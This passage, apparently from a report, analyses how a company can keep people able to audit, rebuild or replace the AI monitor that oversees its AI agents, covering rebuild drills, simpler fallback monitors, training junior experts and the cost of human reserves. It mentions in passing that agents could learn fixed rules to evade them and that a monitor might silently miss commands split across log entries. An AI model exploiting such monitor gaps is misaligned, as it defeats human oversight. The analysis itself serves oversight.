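Grid operators face a similar loop after a total blackout, because most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. In the Ukrainian attack, the regional companies could draw power from the national grid once their staff had closed the breakers, but in a black start there is no live grid to draw from.

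Operators begin with a few power stations that can start from a battery, a diesel generator or stored water. They use one of these to power a line to a larger station, and start that. Then they reconnect customers in small blocks, because a generator that suddenly has to supply too much slows down and may shut itself off. Several separate areas can grow at the same time. Before joining two of them, operators have to synchronize their alternating current.

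Grid operators would not black out a region just for practice, so they rehearse parts of the restoration separately. North American reliability rules require every black-start unit to be tested at least once every three years and staff to be trained on the restoration plan every year. Operators must also verify the whole plan every five years, but may do so by simulation.

Tests can miss problems that appear in a real emergency. When South Australia lost its entire grid in September 2016, both power stations under contract to restart it failed to do so. Operators restored supply mainly through a line from neighbouring Victoria, which still had power. A company that plans to rebuild its monitor should likewise check whether the plan has an overlooked dependence on an outside system, such as a cloud provider whose own controls run on the same AI model.

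### Rebuilding a small monitor in five days

The company could start with the simplest part of its control infrastructure, the fixed-rule program that guards its passwords. The rebuilt version would have to handle about 17 commands a second (1,000 agents each issuing 60 an hour), which an ordinary computer can manage even with inefficient code. It must let an engineer suspend every agent, and the agents must also stop if it crashes.

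The team would get a description of the commands that agents can issue and a human-written list of what to block. It would not get the old source code or any document that an AI model wrote. It would work on a computer with no network connection, using printed manuals and a compiler released before AI wrote much software. The organisers could check that compiler with Wheeler's test. Old tools have known security holes, so the company would have to rebuild the program with patched versions of those tools and check that it behaved the same way before relying on it.

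The organisers should draw the team by lot from the engineers who would be available in a real emergency, excluding anyone who wrote the original. As in the switch-off drills, a second team should have no veterans, only people who joined after AI agents took over the coding. As at Livermore, the teams should put questions to the organisers in writing, so that there is a record of how much help they got.

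Five days would be a reasonable first limit, but the organisers should let a team that misses it carry on. If the team finishes after three weeks, the company has learned its real lead time for this component. It then has to be able to suspend the agents, or watch a few of them by hand, for that long.

People outside the team should write the tests and try them on the existing program first. The tests should include harmless, dangerous and garbled commands, and a sudden loss of power. The company could then run both programs on a month of recorded commands and investigate every case where their outputs differ. Some differences will come from faults in the new program, but others may come from faults in the old one or from useful behaviour that nobody had written down, as with the impurity in Fogbank.

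Finally, the team should switch off a test copy of the whole system and restart its parts in order, as in a black start. They might find that engineers can't log in until the monitor approves their session, while the monitor can't start until an engineer logs in. Reading either program's code on its own would not reveal this.

### Settling for something simpler and slower

If the AI monitor does work that people could never do, the team should aim to build a simpler system that keeps a smaller operation safe, rather than a copy of the monitor.

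Even a crude program could let ten reviewers oversee far more than the 50 agents they could watch by hand. If it could safely clear 97% of commands and hold the rest for the reviewers, each reading 300 an hour, they could cover 100,000 commands an hour, enough for more than 1,600 agents. These numbers are invented, and the estimate depends mostly on whether the program can clear commands safely. Fixed rules would still miss subtle attacks, and an agent that had studied the rules could try to stay within them.

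The company can limit that danger by restricting what the agents may do while the simple program is in charge. The program can't detect faults hidden in long pieces of code, so agents would have to stop changing software that customers use until people could review the changes. They could still summarise documents or run tests on an isolated computer. The specification of the exercise should list the permitted tasks, because the program is good enough only for supervising those tasks.

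People will probably resist a lower standard, sometimes with good reason. In 2000 the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank to the substitute because Fogbank had a record of successful nuclear tests, and the computer models of the time could not show that the substitute would work as well. GAO thought that steady research on the substitute might have reassured the Navy before the crisis. By 2009 NNSA could make Fogbank again and no longer needed the substitute, which it was still working to certify. A company should therefore run its simple monitor for a few days every year while the AI monitor still works and can record what the simple one misses.

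## Keeping a supply of new experts

Practice, drills and rebuilding exercises all depend on people who have learned the work. The engineers who used to build monitors by hand will retire or change jobs, and the company will need successors who can do more than approve what an AI model wrote.

Few professions have had to plan for a supply of new experts, because ordinary business produced them as a by-product. Software companies hired juniors to fix small bugs, and law firms hired them to search old cases. The software companies mainly wanted the bugs fixed, but the juniors also learned how the software fitted together, and after some years the best of them could design it. This sequence of junior work, supervision and assessment is the expert pipeline.

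AI can interrupt the supply of new experts by doing junior work itself, so that employers stop hiring juniors. It can also keep employed juniors from learning, if an assistant gives them a finished fix for a bug before they have struggled with it. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, points out that this second problem is harder to detect, because employment figures look healthy and the juniors produce good work.

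### Experts as a commons

Lovett compares a profession's experts to a common pasture, because every employer can hire them and none can keep the others out. An employer that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, but the whole profession bears the loss of having slightly fewer experts in ten years. An employer that trains people may also lose them to one that doesn't. The supply of experts was still renewed in the past, but only because employers needed juniors to do junior work. Lovett calls this "accidental alignment", and AI removes it by removing the need for juniors to do that work.

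Lovett estimates that the damage from cutting junior posts from 2023 onwards would not show until 2030 to 2045, because today's experienced staff began training some 5 to 20 years ago. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) compares the problem to that of ageing computer systems that organisations still depend on but too few people know how to maintain.

The pasture comparison is a little misleading, because hiring an expert doesn't use up expertise the way cattle use up grass. The harm comes entirely from failing to train the next expert. Scarcity also raises experts' pay, which should attract trainees and persuade some employers to teach them. But if pay rises only when the shortage begins in 2035, the engineers who start training then won't have ten years' experience until 2045.

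Lovett's paper is conceptual, and the depletion he describes is a prediction. He thinks most professions are still healthy. His argument also assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight.

### Which professions are most vulnerable

Lovett names five factors that determine how vulnerable an occupation is. The danger is greater if AI can do the tasks that novices used to learn from, and if the work divides easily into pieces to hand to AI. It is smaller if regulation requires supervised practice, if mistakes cause immediately visible disasters, and if a strong professional association can enforce training standards. He therefore considers software engineering, financial analysis and legal research more vulnerable than medicine. Nursing and the building trades are safer still, because novices learn them largely through physical practice.

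Nobody has tested the five factors, and Lovett does not say how to weigh them. Law, for example, is hard to assess because it is tightly regulated but its research work is easy to give to AI.

People who audit control infrastructure do badly on almost every factor. Much of their work is reading code and logs, which AI already does. They seldom need a licence, and no association can make their employers train successors. Their mistakes could be disastrous, but the protection Lovett has in mind comes from disasters that everyone can see at once, and nobody notices when a monitor silently skips log entries.

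### Surface and substantive checking

Lovett distinguishes two levels of checking. Surface checking means making sure an output is consistent, properly formatted and plausible, which people can learn just by working with AI a great deal. Substantive checking means finding out whether the output is right, even when it looks fine, and a person has to know the subject independently to do it.

Suppose an AI model rewrites part of the monitor. A surface check would catch code that crashes or contradicts its description. A more substantive check might reveal that the new version ignores any command an agent splits across two log entries. An engineer who has traced such commands by hand would think to look for this flaw, but a junior who has only reviewed finished code might not. The junior could still have an excellent review record, because most changes contain no flaw this subtle.

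Lovett's main experimental evidence is a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, in which 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations but still followed bad advice. He concludes that they could tell something was wrong but didn't know enough to say what. They may instead have known enough but deferred to the AI anyway, like the radiologists who accepted wrong AI suggestions. Lovett partly allows for this by adding that people also need the habit of questioning an answer, which juniors learn from seniors who have it.

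### What has happened to junior jobs

The most-cited evidence that junior posts are disappearing comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms by September 2025, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. These are occupations in which a language model could speed up many of the tasks. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

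The gap has since widened. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the shortfall at 19% as of June. From November 2022, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On this measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15%. The measure is simpler than the one behind the 16% figure, and the two are not directly comparable.

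Employers did this mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, and were absent where people mainly use it to help with tasks they do themselves. This is roughly what Lovett's account predicts.

It is less clear that AI is the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect on hiring, because AI is good at what people learn in formal education. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But by then they had only returned to their pre-pandemic position, and they have kept falling since.

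A bigger worry is that the ADP sample, which leans towards large firms, may exaggerate the decline. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance.

Government employment records show a result closer to ADP's. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of fewer hires. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to interest rates. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, when few employers could have handed much junior work to a chatbot, so either employers held back in anticipation or something else also contributed. Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into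 Disruption* (2026), finds that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates in the United States was no higher than usual for the season in the summer of 2026. It also had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

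*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) tracked all private-sector jobs in Norway to February 2026. It estimated a relative decline in employment of about zero for young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, with a wide margin of error. It found some decline in particular occupations, such as software development.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that using chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours. Junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI had declined in Denmark too, but the firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the loss of junior jobs, because it compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. However, the records end in December 2024, before AI agents wrote much of anyone's code.

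Swedish results fall in between. Hernæs and Kostøl report that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% by the first half of 2025, while employment of the oldest workers rose slightly. Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), who did the Swedish study, conclude that AI has changed whom employers hire more than how many.

Some economists think interest rates explain most of the American decline. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) cites economists at Google, who point out that the decline began before ChatGPT was widely available and coincided with sharp rate rises. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the ADP result, but the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which may be a poor guide to how office work responded in 2022.

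Unemployment is the wrong measure of the supply of new experts, because a graduate who would have become a programmer but now sells insurance is employed but isn't learning to program. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that the entire decline in employment among young AI-exposed workers would add only 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. A profession could lose many of its trainees without changing that rate much.

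Even a permanent 19% shortfall in junior hiring would probably leave a profession with only about a fifth fewer experts, and a company that needs ten auditors could still find them. Giving juniors finished answers from AI might do more damage than hiring fewer of them, because it can affect every junior who does get hired. Researchers can't tell from payroll records whether this is happening.

### Reserving posts for juniors

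The most direct remedy is for an employer to keep a fixed number of junior posts whether or not AI could do the work. The employer pays the salaries and gives up some of its senior engineers' time. The number of trainees can be large. Suppose a company needs ten auditors who each stay for five years, so it has to replace two a year. If training takes three years and a third of trainees leave before the end, it must take on three a year and may have nearly as many trainees as auditors.

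An employer can easily meet such a quota without training anybody, by giving an existing job a new title or by hiring a junior to approve AI output all day. A professional association could set the quota and inspect the training. Lovett draws here on Elinor Ostrom's research into communities that looked after shared resources for generations through clear membership, monitoring and penalties that increased with repeated offences. Ostrom found that such rules usually grew out of local experiment, so different professions should probably try different ones. There is no comparable evidence that quotas produce experts. The ADP data suggest only that quotas would target the right stage, since the decline comes from hiring.

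### Unaided cases before access to AI

Employers can also require juniors to complete a minimum number of cases before they get AI assistance. The company might require 50 log investigations. Lovett suggests phasing in AI like this, along with separate "learning spaces" where AI is not allowed. The slower work would hurt the employer and might hurt its customers. A hospital could hardly justify withholding a useful tool from real patients so that a trainee could practise, but the trainee could practise on old scans for which doctors already know the answer. Juniors at the company could likewise practise on past changes to its monitor.

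Juniors could get round the rule by using a chatbot on their own phones or choosing the 50 easiest cases. The evidence supports unaided practice in general, but no particular number of cases. Lovett cites a 2024 experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which people did a skill-building task better with AI help, but lost the advantage when they later worked without it. Any minimum will be somewhat arbitrary, like the three landings required of pilots. The company should let juniors take a test on planted faults once they reach the minimum, and give access to the AI only to those who pass.

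### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

After juniors start using AI, they can still record their own verdict on each case before seeing the AI's. This takes a few minutes per case, far less time than a separate training programme. The employer can also keep track of how well juniors perform unaided by later comparing these verdicts with the correct answers.

Juniors who must enter a verdict before seeing the AI's answer can evade the requirement by typing anything. A company could discourage this by scoring the first verdicts, but tying the scores to pay would give juniors a reason to ask another AI model first. It would be better to keep the scores out of pay reviews and have juniors discuss their wrong verdicts with a senior colleague.

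The evidence is encouraging but indirect. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, which Lovett cites, doctors using AI diagnosed better when the procedure made them engage actively with the AI's reasoning. Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions. Both studies measured performance with the AI present, so they don't show whether anybody became better at working alone, which is what the company needs to know.

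### Licensing examinations without AI

An examination taken without AI tests what candidates can do but doesn't prescribe how they train. Candidates or their employers pay the fees, and the profession pays for writing new questions and supervising the examination. The examination also gives juniors a more direct personal reason to practise without AI than the other measures do.

Besides ordinary cheating, the main weakness of an examination is that candidates can cram for it. A written paper mostly tests knowledge that somebody has already written down, and AI has that too. To test whether candidates can check a system substantively, examiners would have to give them an unfamiliar one with planted faults, as in a reactor operator's simulator test. Candidates would also have to retake the examination every year or two.

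The experiment with Turkish students supports testing people without AI, but nobody knows whether a licensing examination would make a profession keep its training going. Software work usually requires no licence, so such an examination would have nothing to attach to. Lovett suggests voluntary credentials for people who have proved they can work without AI, but these will achieve little unless customers, insurers or regulators ask for them.

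### Public subsidy

If training benefits the whole profession or the whole country, taxpayers could pay for some of it. Lovett mentions tax credits, matching funds and grants for professional associations, all as hypotheses to test. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4463* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would give employers a credit against payroll taxes for the wages and other costs of apprenticeships. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Young, Moran Introduce Legislation to Promote and Expand Apprenticeship Programs* (2026), the credit would also cover mentors' wages. That matters because employers may find it harder to spare a senior engineer's time than to pay a junior's salary.

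Employers could claim the credit for people they would have hired anyway. The bill limits the credit to officially registered programmes, which makes it harder to relabel ordinary jobs as apprenticeships but does not stop employers from claiming for apprentices they already planned to hire. The government could instead pay part of the credit when an apprentice passes a test without AI, but employers would then prefer trainees who needed the least teaching.

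Subsidising courses alone would probably not be enough to maintain a supply of new experts. Lovett cites a review which found that vocational education programmes improved people's chances of getting a first job but had no measurable effect on their long-term earnings. He takes this as a sign that people develop expertise at work. However, earnings are a crude measure of expertise, and the review did not compare courses with apprenticeships in jobs that AI has changed.

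### Whether simulators and AI tutors could train people better

All these measures assume that the old route to expertise is worth protecting, but much of it was tedious and inefficient. A junior might fix the same kind of bug for months, meet one serious fault in a year, and never find out whether a doubtful decision had been right. A simulator could present 50 serious faults in a week and show the answer after each. An AI tutor could give every trainee the patient attention that a busy senior engineer gives only occasionally. Lovett himself leaves open whether AI mentoring could replace entry-level jobs, and he accepts that working with AI can build expertise if people have to try the task themselves first.

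This is plausible, and better training would be a good reason not to preserve junior work for its own sake. But the evidence doesn't yet show that AI training is better. In the Turkish experiment, even the tutor that withheld answers did not measurably raise examination scores. Newer tutors may well do better, but nobody has shown that they can turn a novice into an expert, which takes years and includes learning to handle problems that no one has prepared as exercises. Trainees also may not want a purely artificial mentor. In a survey of 860 developers that Lovett cites, respondents resisted AI help with mentoring.

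AI tutoring also doesn't cover the trainee's wages. Junior work partly paid for itself because it fixed the employer's bugs, but fixing a simulated bug is worth nothing to a customer. If AI tutoring cut the time to competence from three years to one, reserved posts and subsidies would be much cheaper, but somebody would still have to pay for that year.

Trainee AI auditors may also learn a model's blind spots if the model that teaches them wrote the monitor they will inspect. The company could use AI tutors for most of the course but have people write some of the exercises, including some with faults the model has missed. It could also randomly assign new trainees to either simulation with an AI tutor or supervised junior work, then test both groups after a year by having them search an unfamiliar monitor for planted faults without AI.

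## What preservation costs

An organisation that keeps people able to work without AI has to pay trainees' wages and the cost of instructors and tests. It also loses output while the trainees practise, and has to accept the mistakes they make when working unaided. Managers will probably notice the lost output first, but it may not be the largest cost.

### Output lost to practice

Suppose AI lets a reviewer do s times as much work as she could do alone, and she spends a share p of her time working without it. She produces s units in an hour with AI and 1 unit in an hour without it, so her average falls from s to (1 − p)s + p. As a share of what she could have produced, the loss is

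p(s − 1) / s = p(1 − 1/s)

If she works unaided for 10% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| AI multiplies her output by | Units per hour, always using AI | Units per hour, 10% unaided | Units lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 90.1 | 9.9 | 9.9% |

The share of output lost to practice never exceeds 10%, however good the AI becomes. The absolute loss keeps growing, so a manager who counts the work left undone will see practice displacing more and more work. But the company can make up the difference by hiring, since the new reviewer would use AI too. At s = 10, a team of ten needs about one extra person to restore its output, and with a far better AI it would still need only 1.1.

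Only people in the reserve have to practise. If a company has 1,000 equally productive engineers and ten of them spend a tenth of their time working without AI, it loses at most 0.1% of its engineering output.

The formula assumes that the unaided work is useful. An hour spent on a copy of the monitor produces nothing for customers, so practising there loses the full 10% of output. At s = 2 that is twice the loss from practising on real work, but at s = 10 it is only one percentage point more. As AI improves, a company therefore has less reason to make people practise on real work, where their mistakes could do harm.

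Some practice takes only minutes. Singh and colleagues mention, for example, that the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

### When the AI has to wait for a person

Reviewers can practise while the AI carries on working. The cost is very different if every job has to pass through a person.

An AI that works ten times as fast as a person finishes a ten-hour job in one hour. If a person has to do one hour of that work by hand and the AI does the rest, the job takes 1.9 hours, and a team handling one job at a time completes 47% fewer jobs. With an AI that works 100 times as fast, the job takes 1.09 hours instead of 0.1, and the team completes 91% fewer. The person does a tenth of the original work in both cases, but the loss approaches 100% as the AI gets faster. Hiring more people would let the team run several jobs at once, but each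 would still take at least an hour.

The company's 1,000 agents issue 60,000 commands an hour, and its ten reviewers together can read 3,000. If they had to approve every command, 95% of the agents' work would stop. If they had to approve only the 1% that nobody could undo, two reviewers could keep up.

Requiring people to approve an AI's work can also make results worse. In a 2024 meta-analysis cited by Singh and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was better than the people. The common objection that human oversight slows work to human speed is therefore a good argument against having people approve everything, but a weak one against having them practice working without AI.

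### Trainees, tests and mistakes

A rough budget for the company's reserve, using invented figures, shows how the other costs might compare. Each of the ten reviewers costs $300,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work, and each trainee costs $150,000.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | 10% of reviewers' time, made up by hiring | $330,000 |
| Trainees | Eight, none yet doing useful work | $1,200,000 |
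| Instructors | A tenth of a senior reviewer's time for each trainee | $240,000 |
| Tests | Two a year, each with 200 new cases | $400,000 |
| Total | | $2,170,000 |

Trainees and their instructors make up two-thirds of the total cost, and practice accounts for less than a sixth. The trainees would cost less if they did some useful work.

Tests cost more than practice here because the fresh, verified cases that Gan and Gan recommend take time to prepare. The budget allows four hours to write and verify each case, and 12 minutes for each reviewer to judge it. Writing cases accounts for two-thirds of the testing cost, and this expense is the same for ten reviewers as for a hundred. Several companies could save money by sharing a set of cases, provided they kept it away from their reviewers and out of AI training data. Time spent on tests is also unaided practice, and counting it as practice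 would save about $130,000.

The budget leaves out the harm from mistakes, which can be large if people practise on real work. In Gan and Gan's organisation with the middle checker, the staff and checker together miss 8.9% of errors, and the staff alone miss 50%. If the staff reviewed a tenth of real changes without the checker, the organisation would miss 13.0% of errors overall, nearly one and a half times as many. It can avoid most of these extra misses by running the checker on the same changes before they take effect.

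### What pilots and reactor operators spend

Pilots spend fairly little time on recurrent training. *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too*, an airline captain's column in Flying, describes a two-day simulator session that captains over 40 must pass every six months. That is four days a year, or 2% of a 200-day working year. Travel, online courses and check flights add to the total, but only part of the simulator time is hand-flying.

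The airline also has to pay for the simulator and the instructor. The FAA's *Labor Cost Factors* lists simulator-based training for general aviation, which includes business jets, as a cost per pilot, separate from salary. This cost depends on how many people have to stay qualified, no matter how rarely anyone needs their skill.

The rules for reactor operators set hours and tests but not a budget. The 56 or 60 hours they must work each quarter cost almost nothing extra for someone already on shift, because the plant needs a crew anyway. They cost more for a licensed manager who has to leave other work. If an operator's time costs $100 an hour, the 40 supervised hours required after a lapse cost $4,000 in that operator's time. The plant also pays for instructors, a simulator and the annual test, whether or not a licence lapses.

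### What the nuclear weapons budget buys

The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts spending on nuclear weapons work at $19.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $20.4 billion in 2026. A separate law passed in 2025 added $3.9 billion. The department requested $27.4 billion for 2027.

Most of this money pays for things other than preserving skill, including new warheads, factories, transport and guards. Williams (2026), the head of the agency that runs the programme, told Congress that it would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on production. The part closest to stewardship, which covers research, design, certification and the annual assessments, received $3.3 billion in 2026, but that also includes work on new weapons.

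The budget of the stockpile responsiveness programme is a closer measure of what practice costs, because the programme does not pay for producing weapons. It received $69 million in 2025 and $70 million in 2026, about a third of one per cent of the weapons budget. The 2025 law added $80 million. The department's tables give two figures for its 2027 request, $153 million and $175 million.

Some of that increase may fund faster weapons development rather than more practice. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the department is combining several existing efforts into a new programme for rapid development. The programme now includes responsiveness, and its budget would rise from $305 million to $499 million.

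The department also requested nothing for its academic programmes in 2027, after they received $100 million in 2026, and plans to restore $26 million in 2028. A Senate committee wanted to authorise more for them than the department had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). By July 2026 a House committee had proposed giving the whole NNSA, which has duties besides weapons, 17% less than it had requested.

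The same budget shows what it costs to recover lapsed production. The department is restarting equipment for a uranium alloy and replacing some processes that it has not used for more than 30 years. Funding for the programmes that include this work would rise from $650 million to $1.7 billion, excluding major construction projects. Much of the increase would pay for new equipment and greater capacity, so lost skill does not account for all of it.

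### Britain's gap in submarine building

Britain's Astute-class nuclear submarines are a better-documented case. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the Ministry of Defence by the research organisation RAND, describes what happened when Britain resumed designing submarines after a long gap.

Almost 20 years had passed since the previous class, the Vanguard, was designed. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many suppliers had left the industry. The yard had kept some of its staff busy with surface ships, but designing these fairly simple ships did little to preserve the skills needed for a nuclear submarine. The surface ships then competed with the Astute for the designers who remained.

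By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. The gap was only one of the causes. The ministry had given responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and had cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four. New design software, which was supposed to save labour, raised costs. The contract also paid the yard for installing pipes and cables, so workers installed some before the design was finished and later had to rip them out.

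RAND criticises the ministry for failing to foresee the effects of the gap and allow for the cost of rebuilding the skill, but it does not conclude that Britain should necessarily have avoided the gap. Keeping a design team would also have been expensive. As an invented example, 200 designers at £100,000 a year would have cost £200 million over ten years. That would have been worth paying if it had prevented more than about 15% of the overrun, but the designers would also have needed realistic submarine work to maintain their skills.

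Britain recovered partly because the United States had kept building submarines. From 2003, about 100 designers and managers from the American builder Electric Boat helped with the Astute, and one of the company's employees eventually became project director. An AI company that loses the ability to build a monitor by hand might also hire help, but only if someone else has kept the skill.

### Scoring knowledge before automating a job

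An organisation would ideally estimate such losses before it automates a role. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way to include tacit knowledge in the decision. Their protocol, developed at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, scores the risk of losing that knowledge from 0 to 1 but does not put a sum of money on it:

knowledge risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

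Codifiability measures how fully people can write a job down as rules. It depends on how much expert judgement the job needs, how often exceptions occur and how good the documentation is. Irreversibility is higher when the job requires more experience and training and when few people hold the knowledge. Criticality depends on how much damage an error would do and how many other tasks rely on the job. In one example, a senior role scores 0.41 for codifiability, 0.44 for irreversibility and 0.64 for criticality, which gives a knowledge risk of 0.56.

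The protocol puts each role through a series of gates. The organisation keeps the human role if automation would bring a net benefit of less than 15%, or if the score for either knowledge risk or lost resilience is 0.70 or more. If the score for regulatory exposure is high, AI does the work under human supervision. If the score for damage to trust is high, AI assists while a person decides. If a role passes every gate but the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more, a person still supervises.

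In the paper's examples, automation would halve the cost of every role, but the protocol recommends automating only some of them. Invoice entry, with a knowledge risk of 0.00, goes to AI, while senior architecture review, at 0.80, stays with people. Incident triage, the first sorting of problems, also stays with people despite a knowledge risk of only 0.08, because its resilience risk is 0.82. The roles are stylised, and the results don't come from real automation decisions.

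A small change in one rating can change the outcome for a role, such as the company's monitor reviewers. Suppose the role scores 0.6 for irreversibility and 0.9 for criticality. If managers rate its codifiability at 0.3, the knowledge risk is 0.73 and the role stays human. If they rate it at 0.4, the risk is 0.69 and the role passes that gate. Managers could also lower the risk score by writing more documents, although the weapons laboratories found that documents preserved only part of what their experts knew.

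The protocol assumes that knowledge risk rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. The senior role that scores 0.56 today would reach 0.71 in five years, so the protocol would approve automation now but require a review then. The people with the knowledge might have left by that time. The protocol also assumes that resilience risk falls as AI becomes more reliable. The risk may instead rise, since more reliable AI can leave staff less able to cope when it fails.

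Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the protocol's weights by consensus within their laboratory and have no validation results yet. They acknowledge that two analysts could score the same job differently, and that a company could adjust the settings to justify cutting costs. The protocol is useful for making managers record why they are removing a human role, but they cannot use it to decide how much practice to pay for.

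### Cheaper ways to cover a failure

Gan and Gan estimate that a modest detection floor would raise one simulated organisation's costs by about 15%. They also point out that an organisation may need few or no human reserves if it has another sufficiently good check or can safely wait.

A second AI monitor from another developer is usually the cheapest way to cover an outage. It doesn't need years of training and can read every command. It is also useful when the company distrusts only the first developer's models. But both monitors may fail together if they run in the same cloud, read the same faulty log or rely on the same wrong specification. A government order broader than the one in June 2026 could also remove both. If the company distrusts advanced AI in general, adding a second model will not resolve that distrust.

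Older software costs little to keep when the work has changed little since people last checked the software. The company could keep an earlier monitor or the small program with fixed rules. The main weakness of older software is that agents may have learned to do things its makers never considered. It may also depend on the same compiler or libraries as the current monitor, and someone must be able to fix its security holes. The company would therefore still need a human reserve, though a smaller one.

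Delay works well for decisions that can wait, such as releasing a new feature. It does little harm if a trusted checker will be back tomorrow, but it achieves nothing if no checker is coming. Delay protects only the decisions the company holds back, and it cannot undo damage from commands the monitor has already missed.

Suspending the agents takes even less judgement, provided the switch works independently of the monitor. If suspension costs the company $200,000 a day, a two-day outage once a year costs $400,000, far less than the $2.17 million reserve. Suspension is a poor choice for a hospital or a power grid, where stopping the service could cause serious harm.

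The reserve is more valuable when nobody knows whether the monitor is safe to use again. Suppose people who can inspect and rebuild the monitor would need three weeks to do so, while a company without them would need a year to train some. At the same daily cost, the reserve would prevent about $69 million in lost service. It would pay for itself if this happened more often than about once in 32 years. If the company could use another developer's model to settle the doubt within a week, it would have much less reason to pay for the reserve.

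## Whether competition lets institutions keep it up

If the company loses trust in its monitor only once in 50 years, a reserve of reviewers would save it $69 million, or an average of $1.4 million a year, which is less than the reserve's annual cost of $2.17 million. If the reserve also spares customers and the public $200 million of harm, that adds $4 million a year. The total benefit of $5.4 million a year would then exceed the cost, but the company paying for the reserve would still lose money.

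### Why a rival gains by skipping it

A rival without a reserve saves the $2.17 million immediately and can spend it on lower prices or more AI. Customers notice the lower prices, but they can't see whether a supplier's staff could audit its monitor, so few will pay extra for that ability. In most years nothing goes wrong, and the company with a reserve looks expensive. Eventually its managers cut the reserve, and then neither company can check its monitor. Both might have kept a reserve if each had been sure the other would. Lovett's argument about the commons of experts has the same structure.

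Competition doesn't force companies to cut every cost that a rival avoids, so the argument is weaker than it looks. If the company employs 1,000 engineers at $300,000 each, the reserve adds 0.7% to that cost, which a successful company can easily absorb.

Acting on the reviewers' doubts can cost much more. Suspending the agents for three weeks would cost $4.2 million in lost service while rivals' agents kept working. Replacing the AI monitor with a simpler one that people can audit might slow every agent for years. A company under competitive pressure may therefore keep its reviewers but ignore them when they say the agents should stop.

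### AI reliability and the value of a fallback

Singh and colleagues model this decision for one firm over two periods. They distinguish improvements in an AI's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from improvements in its reliability, which is how often it works. A coding model becomes more capable if it writes better programs, and more reliable if engineers have to do the job without it less often.

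A worker who is less skilled than the AI lowers output by taking part while the AI works. The firm therefore involves such a worker only to have a better fallback in the next period. It aims for a level of skill s* at which a little more skill would no longer be worth its cost:

W′(s*) = λRπ₂ − λRδ / [β(φπ₁ + γ)]

The left side is the extra pay a slightly more skilled worker earns. On the right, λR is the revenue from a full workload done correctly, and π₂ is the chance that the AI fails in the next period, so λRπ₂ is what the extra skill would earn as a fallback. The last term is the cost of building that skill through work today. It rises with δ, the worker's influence on output, and falls if involvement builds skill quickly. As before, φ and γ are the rates of learning and skill loss. The current failure rate is π₁, and β discounts future income.

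The AI's future capability does not appear in the formula. A more capable AI produces more when it works, but at those times the firm leaves the job to the AI and gets nothing from the worker's skill. Greater reliability lowers π₂, so the firm wants to keep less skill.

In one of the paper's charts, the AI's current capability is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a worker's skill is 0.25. With these settings, the formula implies that a firm should route 61% of today's work through the worker if it expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period. If it expects a 30% failure rate, it should leave everything to the AI. Raising the AI's future capability from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change either result. The drop from 61% to zero is unrealistically sudden because pay in this example rises almost in proportion to skill. But in the one-firm model, greater AI reliability never increases the worker's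 involvement.

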